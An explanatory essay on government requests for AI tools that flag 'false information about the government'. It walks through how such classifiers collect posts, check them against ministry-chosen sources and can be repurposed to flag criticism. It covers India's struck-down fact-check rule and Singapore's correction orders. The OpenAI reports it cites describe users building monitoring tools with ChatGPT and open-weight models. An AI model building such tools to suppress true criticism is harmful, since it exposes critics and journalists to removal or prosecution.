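# Government requests for AI that flags misinformation about the government

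## What the government asks for and who is involved

Governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to look for false statements about themselves online, and some ask AI companies for help. In a hypothetical case, a ministry of information asks a developer, the company that trains an AI model and sets the terms of its use, for a tool that scans public social media posts and flags "false information about the government". Its officials mention a recent false and harmful rumour that the state had run out of money for pensions, which sent old people to queue outside banks. But the tool would also scan a post by an ambulance driver: "The health ministry paid double the market price for its new ambulances. This government is a disgrace."

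The ministry and the driver are invented, but Egypt has a similar tool. *Egypt to use AI to tackle false news with harsher penalties considered* (Tabikha, 2025) describes a platform that the Egyptian cabinet's information centre had developed and was testing. It analyses published news and images and picks out reports about the state, society and the economy that officials consider "false or misleading". Prime Minister Mostafa Madbouly said that the government welcomed constructive criticism but would act against people who "intentionally spread false information". International rights organisations call Egypt's media environment highly restricted and cite prosecutions of journalists and social media users over material that the authorities deemed inaccurate.

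Madbouly's word "intentionally" points to the difference between misinformation and disinformation, which requests of this kind often blur. *Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whether or not the person spreading it knows that it is false. *Disinformation* is false information that someone spreads with intent to deceive. A pensioner who forwards the bank rumour to warn her sister spreads misinformation, while whoever made it up to cause a panic spread disinformation. The two messages may be identical, so a program that reads only the text cannot tell them apart. *Fake news* is a looser term. It used to mean invented stories presented as journalism, and politicians now apply it to almost any report they dispute. Several countries nevertheless have fake-news laws, which let the state correct, remove, block or punish statements because it holds them to be false.

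A request can also name one problem and specify a tool for another. In May 2026 Kenya's broadcasting department asked parliament for 2.7 billion shillings for AI software, a central communications office and related costs. According to Techweez's *Government Seeks KES 2.7 Billion to Deploy AI Tools* (2026), the department's principal secretary cited misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation", which usually means true information spread to do harm. The 400 million shillings for monitoring software would go to sentiment analysis, which sorts posts by whether their tone is favourable or hostile, not by whether they are true. Such software would flag the driver's post for the word "disgrace" and might miss the pension rumour.

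### The tool, step by step

The tool first has to collect posts. Platforms can sell access to their data, limit it, or block programs that copy pages automatically. Within those limits, the ministry or its contractor chooses whether to collect by topic, such as every public post about pensions, or by person, using a list of accounts to watch. OpenAI's case study *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who wanted to collect by person, with a system that would automatically scrape "harmful" information from "key persons".

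Next the tool picks out statements that somebody could check. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had language models break each complex claim into smaller ones that evidence could support or refute. The driver's post would yield the price the ministry paid, the market price, and the claim that the first is twice the second. The tool should drop "This government is a disgrace" here, because no record could show it to be true or false.

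Whether it drops out depends on the instructions. The tool sorts texts into categories such as "false" and "not false" using a *classifier*. Many engineers still build classifiers by training a program on thousands of labelled examples, but a general language model with written instructions can now do the same job. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* describes a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, including prompts that instruct a model how to classify and rank content about public opinion. Its 38 categories range from culture and sports to politically controversial subjects. Nobody has established where the dataset came from, so it is weak evidence about any particular agency. But it illustrates how easily a classifier can be changed from one use to another, because anyone who can edit the prompt can add a category for criticism in an afternoon, without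 training a model.

The tool then compares each claim with a *reference source*, the record against which it checks a statement. This might be a ministry's announcements, a court file, an auditor's report or the open web. Lin and Chen's team used the web. Their system searched Google for the claim, took the title and snippet of the top result, and had the model summarise the relevant facts as evidence. The last stage is

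$$\{r, y\} \leftarrow \text{LLM}(C, \{c_1, \dots, c_k\}, e)$$

where $C$ is the original claim, $c_1$ to $c_k$ are the smaller claims, $e$ is the evidence, $r$ is a written justification and $y$ is the verdict. Apart from whatever the model remembers from its training, $e$ is the only link between the verdict and the world outside the post. If the ministry replaces Google with its own press archive, every line of the procedure stays the same and the verdict on the ambulances may reverse.

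Fact-checking systems have no general defence against this. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) explains that in the standard method, evidence documents "are assumed to be factual", so they have to be trustworthy. The customer usually picks these documents. Thairath Online reports that Thailand's digital ministry has a partnership to verify news with government sources as the primary reference, and that it plans to use AI to help sort true news from fake and distorted news.

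If the verdict is "false", the classifier attaches a *flag*, a mark on the text before anyone has acted on it. Modern systems can also attach an explanation. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes an entry to an automated fact-checking competition that uses a small language model to write a fact-checking article with citations. The system gives the model a verdict that professional fact-checkers have already reached, so that it writes an article that supports the verdict. This saves labour for a newsroom, but a ministry could supply its own verdict in the same way and get a fluent justification for it.

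A person should then review the flags. In the running example, an official or an employee of the contractor decides which posts go further. In Egypt, specialised monitoring units evaluate disputed content and take legal steps where they see a need. Al-Ahram Online's *Egypt moves to tighten penalties, expand data access* reports a recommendation to place early-warning units in every ministry. Review works as a check only if the reviewer is willing to overrule the machine. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* (Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which people often accepted an AI tool's suggestions without checking them, even when the suggestions were wrong. An official whose department is the target of the post has a further reason to agree with the flag.

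The last step is action, which varies widely. The mildest form is a public reply from the government. *Secretaries told to check fake news in two hours* (Singh, 2026) reports that in July 2026 India's government told the top civil servants of all ministries to post factual rebuttals on their own accounts within two hours of a misleading post. Other governments ask the platform to remove the post. Malaysia's communications regulator sent platforms 58,266 requests about false content between January 2022 and November 2025, and platforms took down 49,810 items, or 85 per cent, according to Bernama's *Communications Ministry Steps Up Proactive Measures To Curb False Information* (2025). The platform formally decides whether to remove a post, under its own community guidelines. Police, prosecutors and courts control what happens to the author.

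The developer is usually no longer involved by the time anyone acts on the flagged content, and a request that mentions only "flagging" gives it little idea of what it is helping with. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found the same omission in research. Of the 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking they read, 31 per cent proposed to identify misinformation without discussing what would happen to it afterwards.

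### How the request reaches a model

A ministry may negotiate a contract for this kind of work, which Britain's government has bought openly. The *Counter-Disinformation Data Project Business Case* (2021), from DCMS, the department then responsible for digital policy, justified a data project by citing Russian disinformation after the Salisbury poisonings of 2018 and false claims about the coronavirus. A later notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2024), records an award of £2,344,378 to develop and run a "Counter-Disinformation Platform" for a year from February 2024. The site published the notice that November, more than eight months into the contract.

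When negotiating a contract, a developer has its best chance to ask which reference source the tool will use and who will see the flags, and to write the answers into the terms. It has less chance to do this if it deals only with a reseller or contractor. Several parties may share the work. Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, found that officials had paid contractors more than £1 million to search social media on selected topics and pass on posts that seemed to break platforms' rules, and that government units then recommended removals to the platforms. It also found that one unit had monitored criticism of government policy by members of parliament, journalists and Big Brother Watch's own staff, so the group has a stake in the dispute. Governments also use both commercial and in-house tools, as Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, does to detect manipulated media and hostile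 campaigns.

Someone at the ministry, or at its contractor, can skip the negotiation and open an ordinary account. The request is then subject only to the developer's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do, and goes directly to the model, often in pieces. In OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), one user asked ChatGPT to help with project plans and promotional materials for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. OpenAI banned the user but could not verify that any government body had used the tool. In another OpenAI case, the account holders probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and these users reached them through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

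The ministry can also download a model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy. The developer cannot see what the copy does or take it back.

One case combines the last two routes. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, likely of Chinese origin, that used ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool and to write sales pitches for it. The operators said the tool looked for calls to attend human rights protests and passed its findings to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. In the code, the model most often listed for reading and analysing the posts was the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta. The fact-checking entry described earlier runs on a Llama 3.1 model of the same size. OpenAI banned the accounts,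 but that does not stop anyone from running a downloaded copy of Llama.

### When the customer is the subject

Ministries also ask for help against scams and medical rumours. When a tool checks an advertisement for a fake investment fund, or a post that recommends bleach as a cure, the claim is normally not about the ministry. Banks, doctors and researchers have their own evidence, and officials have little stake in the verdict. The ambulance post, however, accuses the ministry's own government, which also keeps the invoices, chooses the reference source and decides what to do about the driver. Schlichtkrull and colleagues sort the people around a fact-checking system into those whose posts it analyses, those who use its output and those who own the model. Their scheme has no separate category for whoever the claim is about. That omission doesn't matter in most fact-checking, but here the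 government is the subject of the claim and also fills at least one of the other roles.

The boundary is not always clear, since a rumour about a vaccine may also be a complaint about the health minister. Nobody is better placed than the ministry to say whether the pension money has gone out, and a tool that didn't use its records would be poor at refuting the rumour that emptied the banks.

Indian judges have disagreed about this arrangement. In April 2023 the government amended its rules for online platforms. Under the text quoted in the Supreme Court of India's *Editors Guild of India v. Union of India* (2024), platforms had to make reasonable efforts not to host information that a government fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading "in respect of any business of the Central Government". A platform that disobeyed would lose its safe harbour, the legal protection from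 liability for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and two press associations challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where the two judges split. *Judgment Matrix of Kunal Kamra* (Gupta, 2024) compares their opinions. Justice Patel held that the rule made the government a judge in its own cause. Justice Gokhale denied that officials are biased merely because the government appoints them, and pointed out that anyone whose post the unit wrongly flagged could go to court.

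Much of the disagreement was about what platforms would do after the unit flagged a post. Tushar Mehta, for the government, told the Supreme Court that a platform could leave the post up with a disclaimer and defend it in court as true. Darius Khambata, for the challengers, expected platforms to take the post down to protect their business. The Malaysian figures fit Khambata's prediction, but they would look much the same if most of the regulator's requests were sound. Khambata also argued that nothing justified creating such a unit only for the central government's business.

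A third judge sided with Patel in September 2024, and the court struck down the rule. The Supreme Court has taken up the government's appeal but refused to suspend the ruling in the meantime, according to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*.

An AI developer that receives the ministry's request has no such court to decide the matter, and a model that receives it through an ordinary account can judge it only from the conversation. Should they help a government find false statements about itself when the same tool can find true reports and criticism that officials want removed, and if so, on what conditions?

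## False statements, criticism and opinion about a government

People post many statements about their government that are neither plainly true nor plainly false. Before deciding whether to help a ministry find false statements, a developer needs to know which statements can be false and which false statements a state may act against.

### Kinds of statement

The statement "Parliament halved the police budget this year" is easy to check because budgets are public documents. If the budget rose by three per cent, the statement is false.

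A tool that checks posts against government announcements will flag true statements that the government denies. Suppose a post says "Police fired live rounds at Saturday's march" and the interior ministry denies it, but surgeons at the city hospital removed bullets from three marchers. The post is true, but a tool that relies on the ministry's announcements will give it the same flag as the budget claim, because both contradict the official record.

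Inferences are harder to classify. In "The police paid for 400 cars and only 200 arrived, so somebody stole the money", both figures may be right. Theft would explain the gap, but so would a late delivery, and an auditor might need a year to find out which it was. India's Evidence Act of 1872, in force until 2024, let a court find a fact proved, disproved or "not proved", as Justice Patel (2024) pointed out in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*. A classifier that has only the categories "false" and "not false" has no equivalent of "not proved", so it must put the theft claim in one of its two categories. If its designer treats unconfirmed claims as false, it will flag most early reports of corruption, since these usually appear before any official has confirmed them.

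"The police are a disgrace" is an opinion, like the last line of the ambulance driver's post. But some opinions also contain a factual claim. "The police are thieves" may be an insult or an accusation, and often readers can tell which only from the rest of the conversation.

Satire is a falsehood that its author expects readers to recognise. For example, the satirical sentence "Police confirm that marchers repeatedly struck officers' batons with their heads" is entirely false. A program that extracts the factual claim and compares it with the record will find a clear contradiction, so it will flag the sentence as misinformation even when every step works as designed.

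A forecast, such as "The pension fund will be empty by March", is not yet true or false. The finance ministry may have a more optimistic forecast, but that contradicts the statement without refuting it. A statement like this can still be dangerous, because it could send pensioners to the banks almost as fast as a rumour that the money had already gone. Many false statements, such as the wrong opening date for a bridge, do no harm.

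People also repeat what others have said. Patel imagined an overseas report that accuses an Indian company of manipulating its share price. In his example, newspapers write that the report exists, and the government calls the information false. He asked whether "the information" would mean the existence of the report or what it alleged.

Patel placed all these statements on a range from "two plus two equals four" to hopes and opinions. In between are judgements about data and doubts about the data themselves, such as doubts about official figures on poverty or deaths from COVID-19. He thought that a government fact-checker would do its damage there, which seems right. But his claim that history offers "few, if any, absolute truths" goes too far. Whether the treasury has paid this month's pensions is a matter of fact, and a government has good reason to want false claims about it corrected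 quickly.

### What human rights law lets a state restrict

Under international human rights law, a state may not suppress a statement merely because it is false. The main text is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty of 1966 that India and most other states have joined. It protects the right to hold opinions, without exceptions, and the right to seek, receive and share information and ideas of all kinds. A state may restrict what people express only if the restriction passes a test with three parts:

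- *Legality.* A law must set out the restriction, precisely enough that people can tell what it forbids and officials cannot apply it as they please.
- *Legitimate aim.* The restriction must protect something on the article's list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- *Necessity.* The state must need the restriction to achieve that aim, and must choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

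The pension rumour could pass the second part, because a run on the banks threatens public order. To show necessity, the ministry would have to explain why it couldn't simply publish proof that it had paid. A ministry would have a much weaker case against the ambulance driver's post, because sparing a ministry embarrassment is not on the list. Appealing to its "reputation" would conflict with General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee's 2011 guidance on Article 19. The committee wrote that states should not prohibit criticism of institutions such as the army or the administration, and that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. It also asked states to consider not punishing untrue statements about public figures that were published by mistake and without malice. Much misinformation, as distinct from disinformation, fits that description.

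Fake-news laws are often too vague to meet the requirement of legality. In 2017, the free-expression monitors of the UN, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights issued a Joint Declaration on "fake news". They said that states should abolish general bans on spreading information when the bans rest on vague ideas such as "false news", and that officials should not spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false. In her 2021 report on disinformation, Irene Khan, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, took the harm to elections, public health and other interests seriously, but wrote that prohibiting false information is not in itself a legitimate aim. A state has to show that the falsehood threatens an interest that human rights law allows it to protect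 by restricting speech.

Declarations and rapporteurs' reports do not bind states as the treaty does. These rules are addressed to states, while companies have separate human-rights responsibilities. A flag does not restrict anyone's speech if its only result is a public reply from the ministry, but the test applies once a flag leads to removal or punishment. Singapore and Thailand have each attached their own consequences to flags. The case about India's approach is useful because that approach falls in between. The Indian government never ordered platforms to delete flagged posts, but it made keeping them risky.

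### The case against India's fact-check unit

India's Press Information Bureau, the central government's press office, had run a fact-check unit since November 2019, publishing corrections that platforms could ignore. The amendment of April 2023 would have given such a unit legal force. *Bombay High Court brings Fact Check Unit saga to a close* (2024), an analysis by the Indian law firm Nishith Desai Associates, sets out how the rule changed. The older rule had covered misinformation that a user "knowingly and intentionally" communicates, and the amendment added whatever the unit flagged about the central government's business. The third judge in the case, Justice Chandurkar, read "knowingly and intentionally" as applying only to the older part. On that reading, the ambulance driver's honesty would not have mattered once the unit had flagged the post.

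In Patel's summary, Mehta, the Solicitor General, argued that there was so much fakery online that somebody had to detect it, and that the platforms had asked the government to step in. He said the unit would only "detect" falsehoods, leaving decisions to others, and would cover government business but not the claims of individual politicians. Mehta also called the state *parens patriae*, the legal guardian of people who cannot protect themselves, though he denied that this was condescending. He drew a comparison with newspapers, which check facts before they print and which nobody accuses of censorship for doing so. Patel agreed that online speech is not immune from checking. The challengers replied that the unit could still flag an article that had passed a newspaper's own checks.

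**Vagueness.** The government's lawyers argued that the words "fake, false or misleading" were capable of "mathematical precision", and supplied ten pages of definitions. In the same submissions, they compared fakery to an elephant, which is hard to describe but easy to recognise. Patel found no guidance on how the unit would reach its findings, or on whether the public could see the material it relied on. "Misleading" troubled him most, because almost any argument against the government's account could fall under it. Mehta asked the judges to read "misleading" as "false", but Patel replied that this would mean deleting the word "misleading" from the rule.

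Justice Gokhale saw little difficulty. Verfassungsblog's *Absolute Truths and Absolutist Control* (2024), a critical comparison of the two opinions, reports her view that "a fact cannot be fake" and that there is nothing to interpret where the alleged fact does not exist. She confined "misleading" to posts that a user had made with malice. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, she also held that the rule did not cover political satire, criticism or opinion. Her version would have been a far better rule than the one the government wrote, and it would have protected the word "disgrace". But the government's text contained none of these limits, and Chandurkar held that a court could not add them.

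**The right to speak falsely.** India's constitution lists eight grounds on which the state may restrict speech, including public order, defamation and incitement to an offence, but not falsity. Gokhale held that the right to free speech never covered false speech, especially reckless falsehood, so the state needed no ground for restricting it. Patel objected to the government deciding which speech was false, though he denied defending a right to lie. He gave the example of a *Financial Times* report on India's economic performance whose statistics the government disputes. He thought the state could restrict fake news on the ground of public order if it called for violence. His position is close to Khan's view that the law should start from the harm, and that falsehood matters if it contributes to that harm.

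The constitution's guarantee of equality also requires the state to have a sound reason for treating one class of people or things differently from another. The rule treated the same article differently in print and online, although the medium does not affect whether it is true. It also gave the central government a protection that no one else had. Patel observed that the Life Insurance Corporation of India, the State Bank of India and the 28 states presumably knew their own business too, but none of them could have its own view of the truth enforced in this way. He saw no reason why the government should get more protection from deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings) than film actors or cricketers get. He answered the suggestion that the government was especially vulnerable by pointing out that it had the information and the reach to respond, and could switch off the internet across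 a whole region.

The legal principle *nemo judex in causa sua* holds that no one should judge a dispute in which they have an interest. English law has applied it strictly. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside a ruling by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won, although nobody thought the shares had influenced him. Chandurkar agreed with Patel that the rule broke this principle, because the government would choose the members of the unit that ruled on claims about the government. The rule gave people no right to a hearing before the unit flagged their statements and no procedure for contesting a flag.

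Gokhale replied that a government appointment does not make an official biased, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the principle never required proof of bias. Her stronger argument was that the author could go to court. Tax offices make the first decision about money the state will receive, and people accept this because they can appeal. She added that the challengers were complaining about abuses that had not yet happened. She also read the rule to mean that a platform would lose its protection only if the post also fell under one of the eight constitutional grounds, which would have left the unit with little power over posts that were merely false.

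The disagreement is partly about how many disputed flags would ever reach a judge. Verfassungsblog's *The Bombay High Court Dismisses the Ministry of Truth* (2024) noted that no platform had challenged the amendment itself, which lends some support to Khambata's prediction that platforms would give way. Patel rejected Mehta's idea of a disclaimer, because the duty was "not to host" such posts. He also thought the government already had a milder remedy that worked. The Press Information Bureau was publishing corrections on subjects from defence to elections, and nobody disputed its right to do so.

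The two judges issued a split verdict on 31 January 2024. The government set up the unit on 20 March, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. Chandurkar, the tie-breaker, gave his opinion on 20 September. He could rule only where the first two judges had disagreed, and he noted that Gokhale had not answered Patel on the special treatment of government business or on the missing procedure. Patel's findings on those points therefore stood, according to Nishith Desai Associates, though Chandurkar also found that the government had shown no good reason for the special treatment. On 26 September a two-judge bench that included Gokhale formally struck down the rule, following the two-to-one majority among the three judges who had given opinions.

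### After the ruling

On 10 March 2026 the Supreme Court sent the government's appeal to a three-judge bench and said it would set out principles for curbing misinformation online, according to Supreme Court Observer. Chief Justice Surya Kant wanted clear guidelines but also worried that false content could damage the nation. When the challengers' lawyers asked who would staff the unit, Mehta replied, "When we see it, we know it is fake", according to The Wire's *Apex Court Urges Balance*. The appeal is still pending.

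The original fact-check unit still operates, and other rules have given officials much of the power that the Bombay court refused them. Verfassungsblog warned in 2024 that this could happen through Rule 3(1)(d), which forbids platforms to host information that any law prohibits. Notices under this rule bypass India's older procedure for blocking content, which requires narrow grounds and written reasons. The Supreme Court upheld that procedure in 2015 partly because of those safeguards. Federal and state agencies, including the police, have been able to send Rule 3(1)(d) notices since 2023, and since 2024 they have sent them through a government website called Sahyog. Officials who send these notices don't have to call a post fake or misleading, so the Bombay judges' objections to those words don't help the post's author.

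In February 2026 the Indian government tightened the system again. Platforms now have three hours instead of 36 to remove content that an authority declares unlawful, and the largest ones must use automated tools to find and remove "exactly identical" content. The rules also require human oversight and regular checks of the tools for accuracy and bias. According to *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026), Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, up from 41,357 in the previous six months. Meta attributes the increase to automated detection of identical copies, not to the number of legal requests.

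The youth wing of the opposition Congress party has sued Meta and the government. It claims the system blocks far more than copies, including a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation that had only the name or picture of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, adds that Instagram restricted the political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account and took down videos by the legal news site LiveLaw about Supreme Court hearings. LiveLaw has brought its own challenge. Meta opposes the youth wing's petition, and the Delhi High Court has adjourned it until 18 January.

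It is unclear how much of the removed material is political. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, cites the Press Information Bureau's statement that most takedowns of the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. It also cites the Software Freedom Law Centre, a digital rights group, which found that most of the content taken down after a youth protest movement this year was political. Both could be true, since they describe different periods. The removed material certainly includes some satire. The same article describes a film critic whose satirical post about a regional party's position on a bill disappeared within hours, after a request from the IT ministry.

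The fact-check unit's findings can still lead to removals if a court adopts them, as happened in the Delhi High Court's *Badminton Association of India v. Union of India* (2026). Posts and news reports had said that ministers and dozens of judges travelled to London in June for a badminton tournament for judges and lawyers. The unit called the claims about the ministers entirely false and said the photographs came from a match in Delhi the previous November. The badminton association asked the court to have the material taken down. On 19 June a single judge agreed and told the government to direct platforms to remove it within 24 hours of notice, along with anything "substantially similar". He found the material false based on the unit's fact-check and the Solicitor General's confirmation of it. The order lists lawyers for the association and the government but none for the publishers.

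Whether a minister flew to London can be checked, and the government may well have been right about it. But the material before the court also included other kinds of statement. One of the listed articles asked who was heeding the prime minister's call for austerity, and another said that "troubling questions remain". The association complained most strongly about a lawyers' union that had called the event a "vulgar display", which is an opinion. The Solicitor General said that two judges had visited London, in a personal capacity. The photographs were real and only their captions were wrong, so a tool that searched for copies of them could also remove posts that corrected the captions. Gokhale had relied on the courts to correct the unit's mistakes, but in this case a High Court judge ruled on posts about judges, including judges of the High Courts.

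## What follows a flag: fake-news laws in Southeast Asia

What happens to the ambulance driver after a flag depends largely on the law of the customer's country. Southeast Asian governments have responded to statements they consider false in a wide range of ways, which the table lists from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | What it would mean for the ambulance post | Where governments have used it |
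|---|---|---|
| Public label | A state office announces that the claim is false. The post stays up. | Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia, Vietnam |
| Correction order | The driver or the platform has to show the government's version beside the post. | Singapore |
| Removal | The platform takes the post down. | Malaysia, Vietnam |
| Blocking | Internet providers cut off the whole website that carried the post. | Singapore, Cambodia |
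| Prosecution | The driver faces a fine or prison. | Every country in this table, and Myanmar and the Philippines |

A label or a correction order can lead to prosecution. In Thailand, the office that publishes labels works alongside police who bring charges. In Singapore, ignoring a correction order is a crime.

### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA) relies mainly on correction orders. According to the POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026), a minister may have one issued if somebody has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the order is in the public interest. The speaker then has to post a notice that the statement is false, a link to the facts, or both, but doesn't have to delete or edit anything. No judge takes part at this stage. If the driver had posted in Singapore,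 the health minister could have decided that the claim about the health ministry's ambulances was false.

The Act defines the public interest broadly enough to include protecting elections from influence and preventing a fall in public confidence in the government. A post about overpriced ambulances could easily lower that confidence. Sparing a ministry embarrassment is not a legitimate aim under Article 19, but Singapore has not joined the treaty that contains the article. During an election campaign, the ministries' top civil servants issue the orders instead of ministers. They issued 20 during the 2020 campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Five years of Pofma* (2024).

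By 1 July 2026 the government had used the Act in 92 cases and issued 146 correction orders to speakers. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 31 January 2025* (2025) listed 82 cases and 134 orders, so the government has since added fewer than one case a month. It had also sent 39 "targeted" orders, which make a platform show the correction to everyone who saw the post, and five general orders, which can also require newspapers and broadcasters to carry a correction. The Act also lets ministers order a speaker to take a statement down, or order a platform to disable access to it or shut out fake accounts, but they had never used any of these three powers.

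Some of the orders dealt with dangerous rumours. In January 2020, for example, the government ordered a correction to a claim on an online forum that a man in Singapore had died of the new coronavirus. Nobody there had died of it at that point. Of the 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023, 21 concerned COVID-19.

Singapore's ministers already seem to have plenty of posts to consider. Between 2021 and January 2025, members of the public used an online form to send the POFMA Office 1,276 reports of possible falsehoods. Ministers issued nine orders about falsehoods described in 37 of those reports, according to MDDI (2025). A classifier could produce 1,276 flags in minutes, but its effect on speech would depend on how many of them ministers acted on.

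### Challenging an order in court

A speaker who disagrees with an order must first ask the minister to cancel it. If the minister refuses, the speaker has 14 days to appeal to the High Court. The filing fee is 200 Singapore dollars, plus small charges for documents, according to the Singapore Courts website. The first three days of the hearing are free, and the court normally schedules the hearing for six working days after it accepts the papers. Companies must hire a lawyer. The process is quick and cheap for a lawsuit. India's fact-check rule offered authors no comparable procedure.

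Winning a challenge is harder. In 2021 the Court of Appeal, Singapore's highest court, heard its first cases under the Act. Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA* summarises them. The opposition Singapore Democratic Party had written that a growing proportion of Singaporean professionals and managers were losing their jobs. The Online Citizen, an independent news site, had repeated a Malaysian group's claims about brutal hangings in Changi Prison. Lower courts had disagreed about who bore the burden of proof, and the Court of Appeal placed it on the speaker. It reasoned that courts presume officials act lawfully, and that speakers could otherwise bring baseless challenges and leave the minister to prove everything.

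To decide an appeal, the court asks five questions:

1. What did the minister take the statement to mean?
2. Does the post contain that statement, as at least an appreciable part of its audience in Singapore would read it?
3. Would a reasonable person take it as a statement of fact?
4. Is it false?
5. Has at least one person in Singapore seen it online?

The second question favours the minister, because an order can stand when only one of a post's reasonable meanings is false. The driver wrote that the ministry "paid double the market price". Suppose the ministry paid twice what a neighbouring country had paid for the same ambulance, but only a third more than the maker's list price. Readers could reasonably take "market price" to mean the list price, which would make the statement false, so the minister could have it corrected. The driver's intention makes no difference, so the Act treats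 misinformation and disinformation alike.

The second question can also help a speaker. The party's appeal succeeded in part because the minister had read one of its claims too broadly. I-CONnect's *Giving Substance to Singapore's Fake News Law* explains that the minister had objected to a claim about the employment of citizens and permanent residents, but the party had written only about citizens. According to the same analysis, the ruling makes the courts, not ministers, the final judges of truth under the Act.

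The court also held that the Act was constitutional. It decided that a correction order doesn't restrict free speech, because speakers can leave their posts up and tell readers that they are contesting the order. The first point is partly persuasive, since the driver's followers could still read about the ambulances. But the driver would also have to publish a notice saying the claim was false while believing it was true. The court added that even a restriction would be lawful because falsehoods that weaken trust in the government can threaten public order, but that reasoning would cover much ordinary political argument.

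### When a website refuses

Singapore's government defends correction orders by saying that readers see both versions. Its dispute with East Asia Forum, an academic website based in Australia, tested this defence. In January 2025 the site published an article by Michael Barr, a political scientist, about Singapore's new prime minister. Eight days later the government ordered a correction. It said the article made false statements, including that the government had misused the cabinet, parliament and police to pursue the private agenda of Lee Hsien Loong, the previous prime minister.

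The site did not comply, despite three reminders. On 24 January MDDI (2025) announced that internet providers would block it in Singapore, saying the correction would have let people "read both versions and make their own judgements". The government also had Meta, LinkedIn and X show the correction to users who saw links to the article. The block covered the whole website, so readers in Singapore lost access to everything the site had published, including the article, but could still read the government's version on government pages. MDDI offered to lift the block if the site complied, so the block was a way to enforce the correction. While it lasted, though, readers in Singapore could not compare both versions, which was MDDI's defence of the correction.

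In an earlier dispute with the same site, in September 2023, the government ordered a correction to an article about scandals in Singapore and blocked the site. A week after the order, East Asia Forum reported that it had removed the article at the request of its author, Chan Ying-Kit, who also apologised publicly. The government then cancelled the order and lifted the block, according to MCI (2023), as the digital ministry was then called. Chan may have decided that the article was wrong. But the order had required only a correction notice, and readers could no longer read the article on the site at all.

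### The Online Citizen

The Online Citizen and its affiliated pages have received 25 correction orders in six years, about a sixth of the total. In 2023 and 2025, ministers made its website and social media pages "Declared Online Locations", a status for pages that have carried at least three falsehoods covered by orders within six months. Such pages must warn their readers and may not earn money.

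On 23 March 2026 the government ordered the site to correct three statements in an article about the reappointment of the attorney-general. It also required the site to publish the correction as a quarter-page notice in *The Straits Times*, the first time it had used its power to require a correction in print. The notice cost the publisher 10,400 Singapore dollars, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *Singapore* (2026), published by a civil society alliance that is critical of the Act. MDDI (2026) told parliament that falsehoods also spread offline and that earlier measures had not stopped the site. It is reasonable to try to reach people who heard a false story second-hand, but requiring such an expensive notice lets a minister in effect fine a small publisher without going to court.

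A second order followed three days later, over an article about the government's response to allegations that two Singaporeans were serving in Israel's army. The Online Citizen said in *Analytical Inference Is not a false statement of fact* (2026) that it would comply, but argued that it had drawn inferences from parliamentary answers, the law and past enforcement. This fails as a general defence, because an inference such as "somebody stole the money" can be false. Still, the 2021 test disadvantages writers who draw inferences, because a minister can treat a sentence as a claim of fact if enough readers reasonably take it as one, even if the writer meant "the evidence suggests".

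The government points to its record in court. MDDI (2026) wrote in March that the site and its affiliated pages had challenged three orders, lost every time, and left 20 others undisputed. The three defeats are evidence that those orders met the legal test. The undisputed orders are weaker evidence, because a small publisher may comply with an order it thinks is wrong if hiring a lawyer would cost more than posting the notice.

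### The first prosecutions

For more than six years nobody faced criminal charges under the Act. The first came on 11 March 2026, when the police and the POFMA Office charged Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a vocal critic of the government, over four TikTok videos. Three of the six charges are for communicating false statements of fact, and the others are for defamation and for promoting ill will between racial groups. In 2023 ministers had ordered him to correct videos about the state pension scheme and about an alleged policy of penalising opposition voters. He received a formal warning in 2024. In 2025 he posted a required correction to a video that said a minister had announced plans to groom mainland Chinese for leadership. His history suggests that the authorities tried milder steps first, and that posting a correction doesn't protect a speaker from prosecution.

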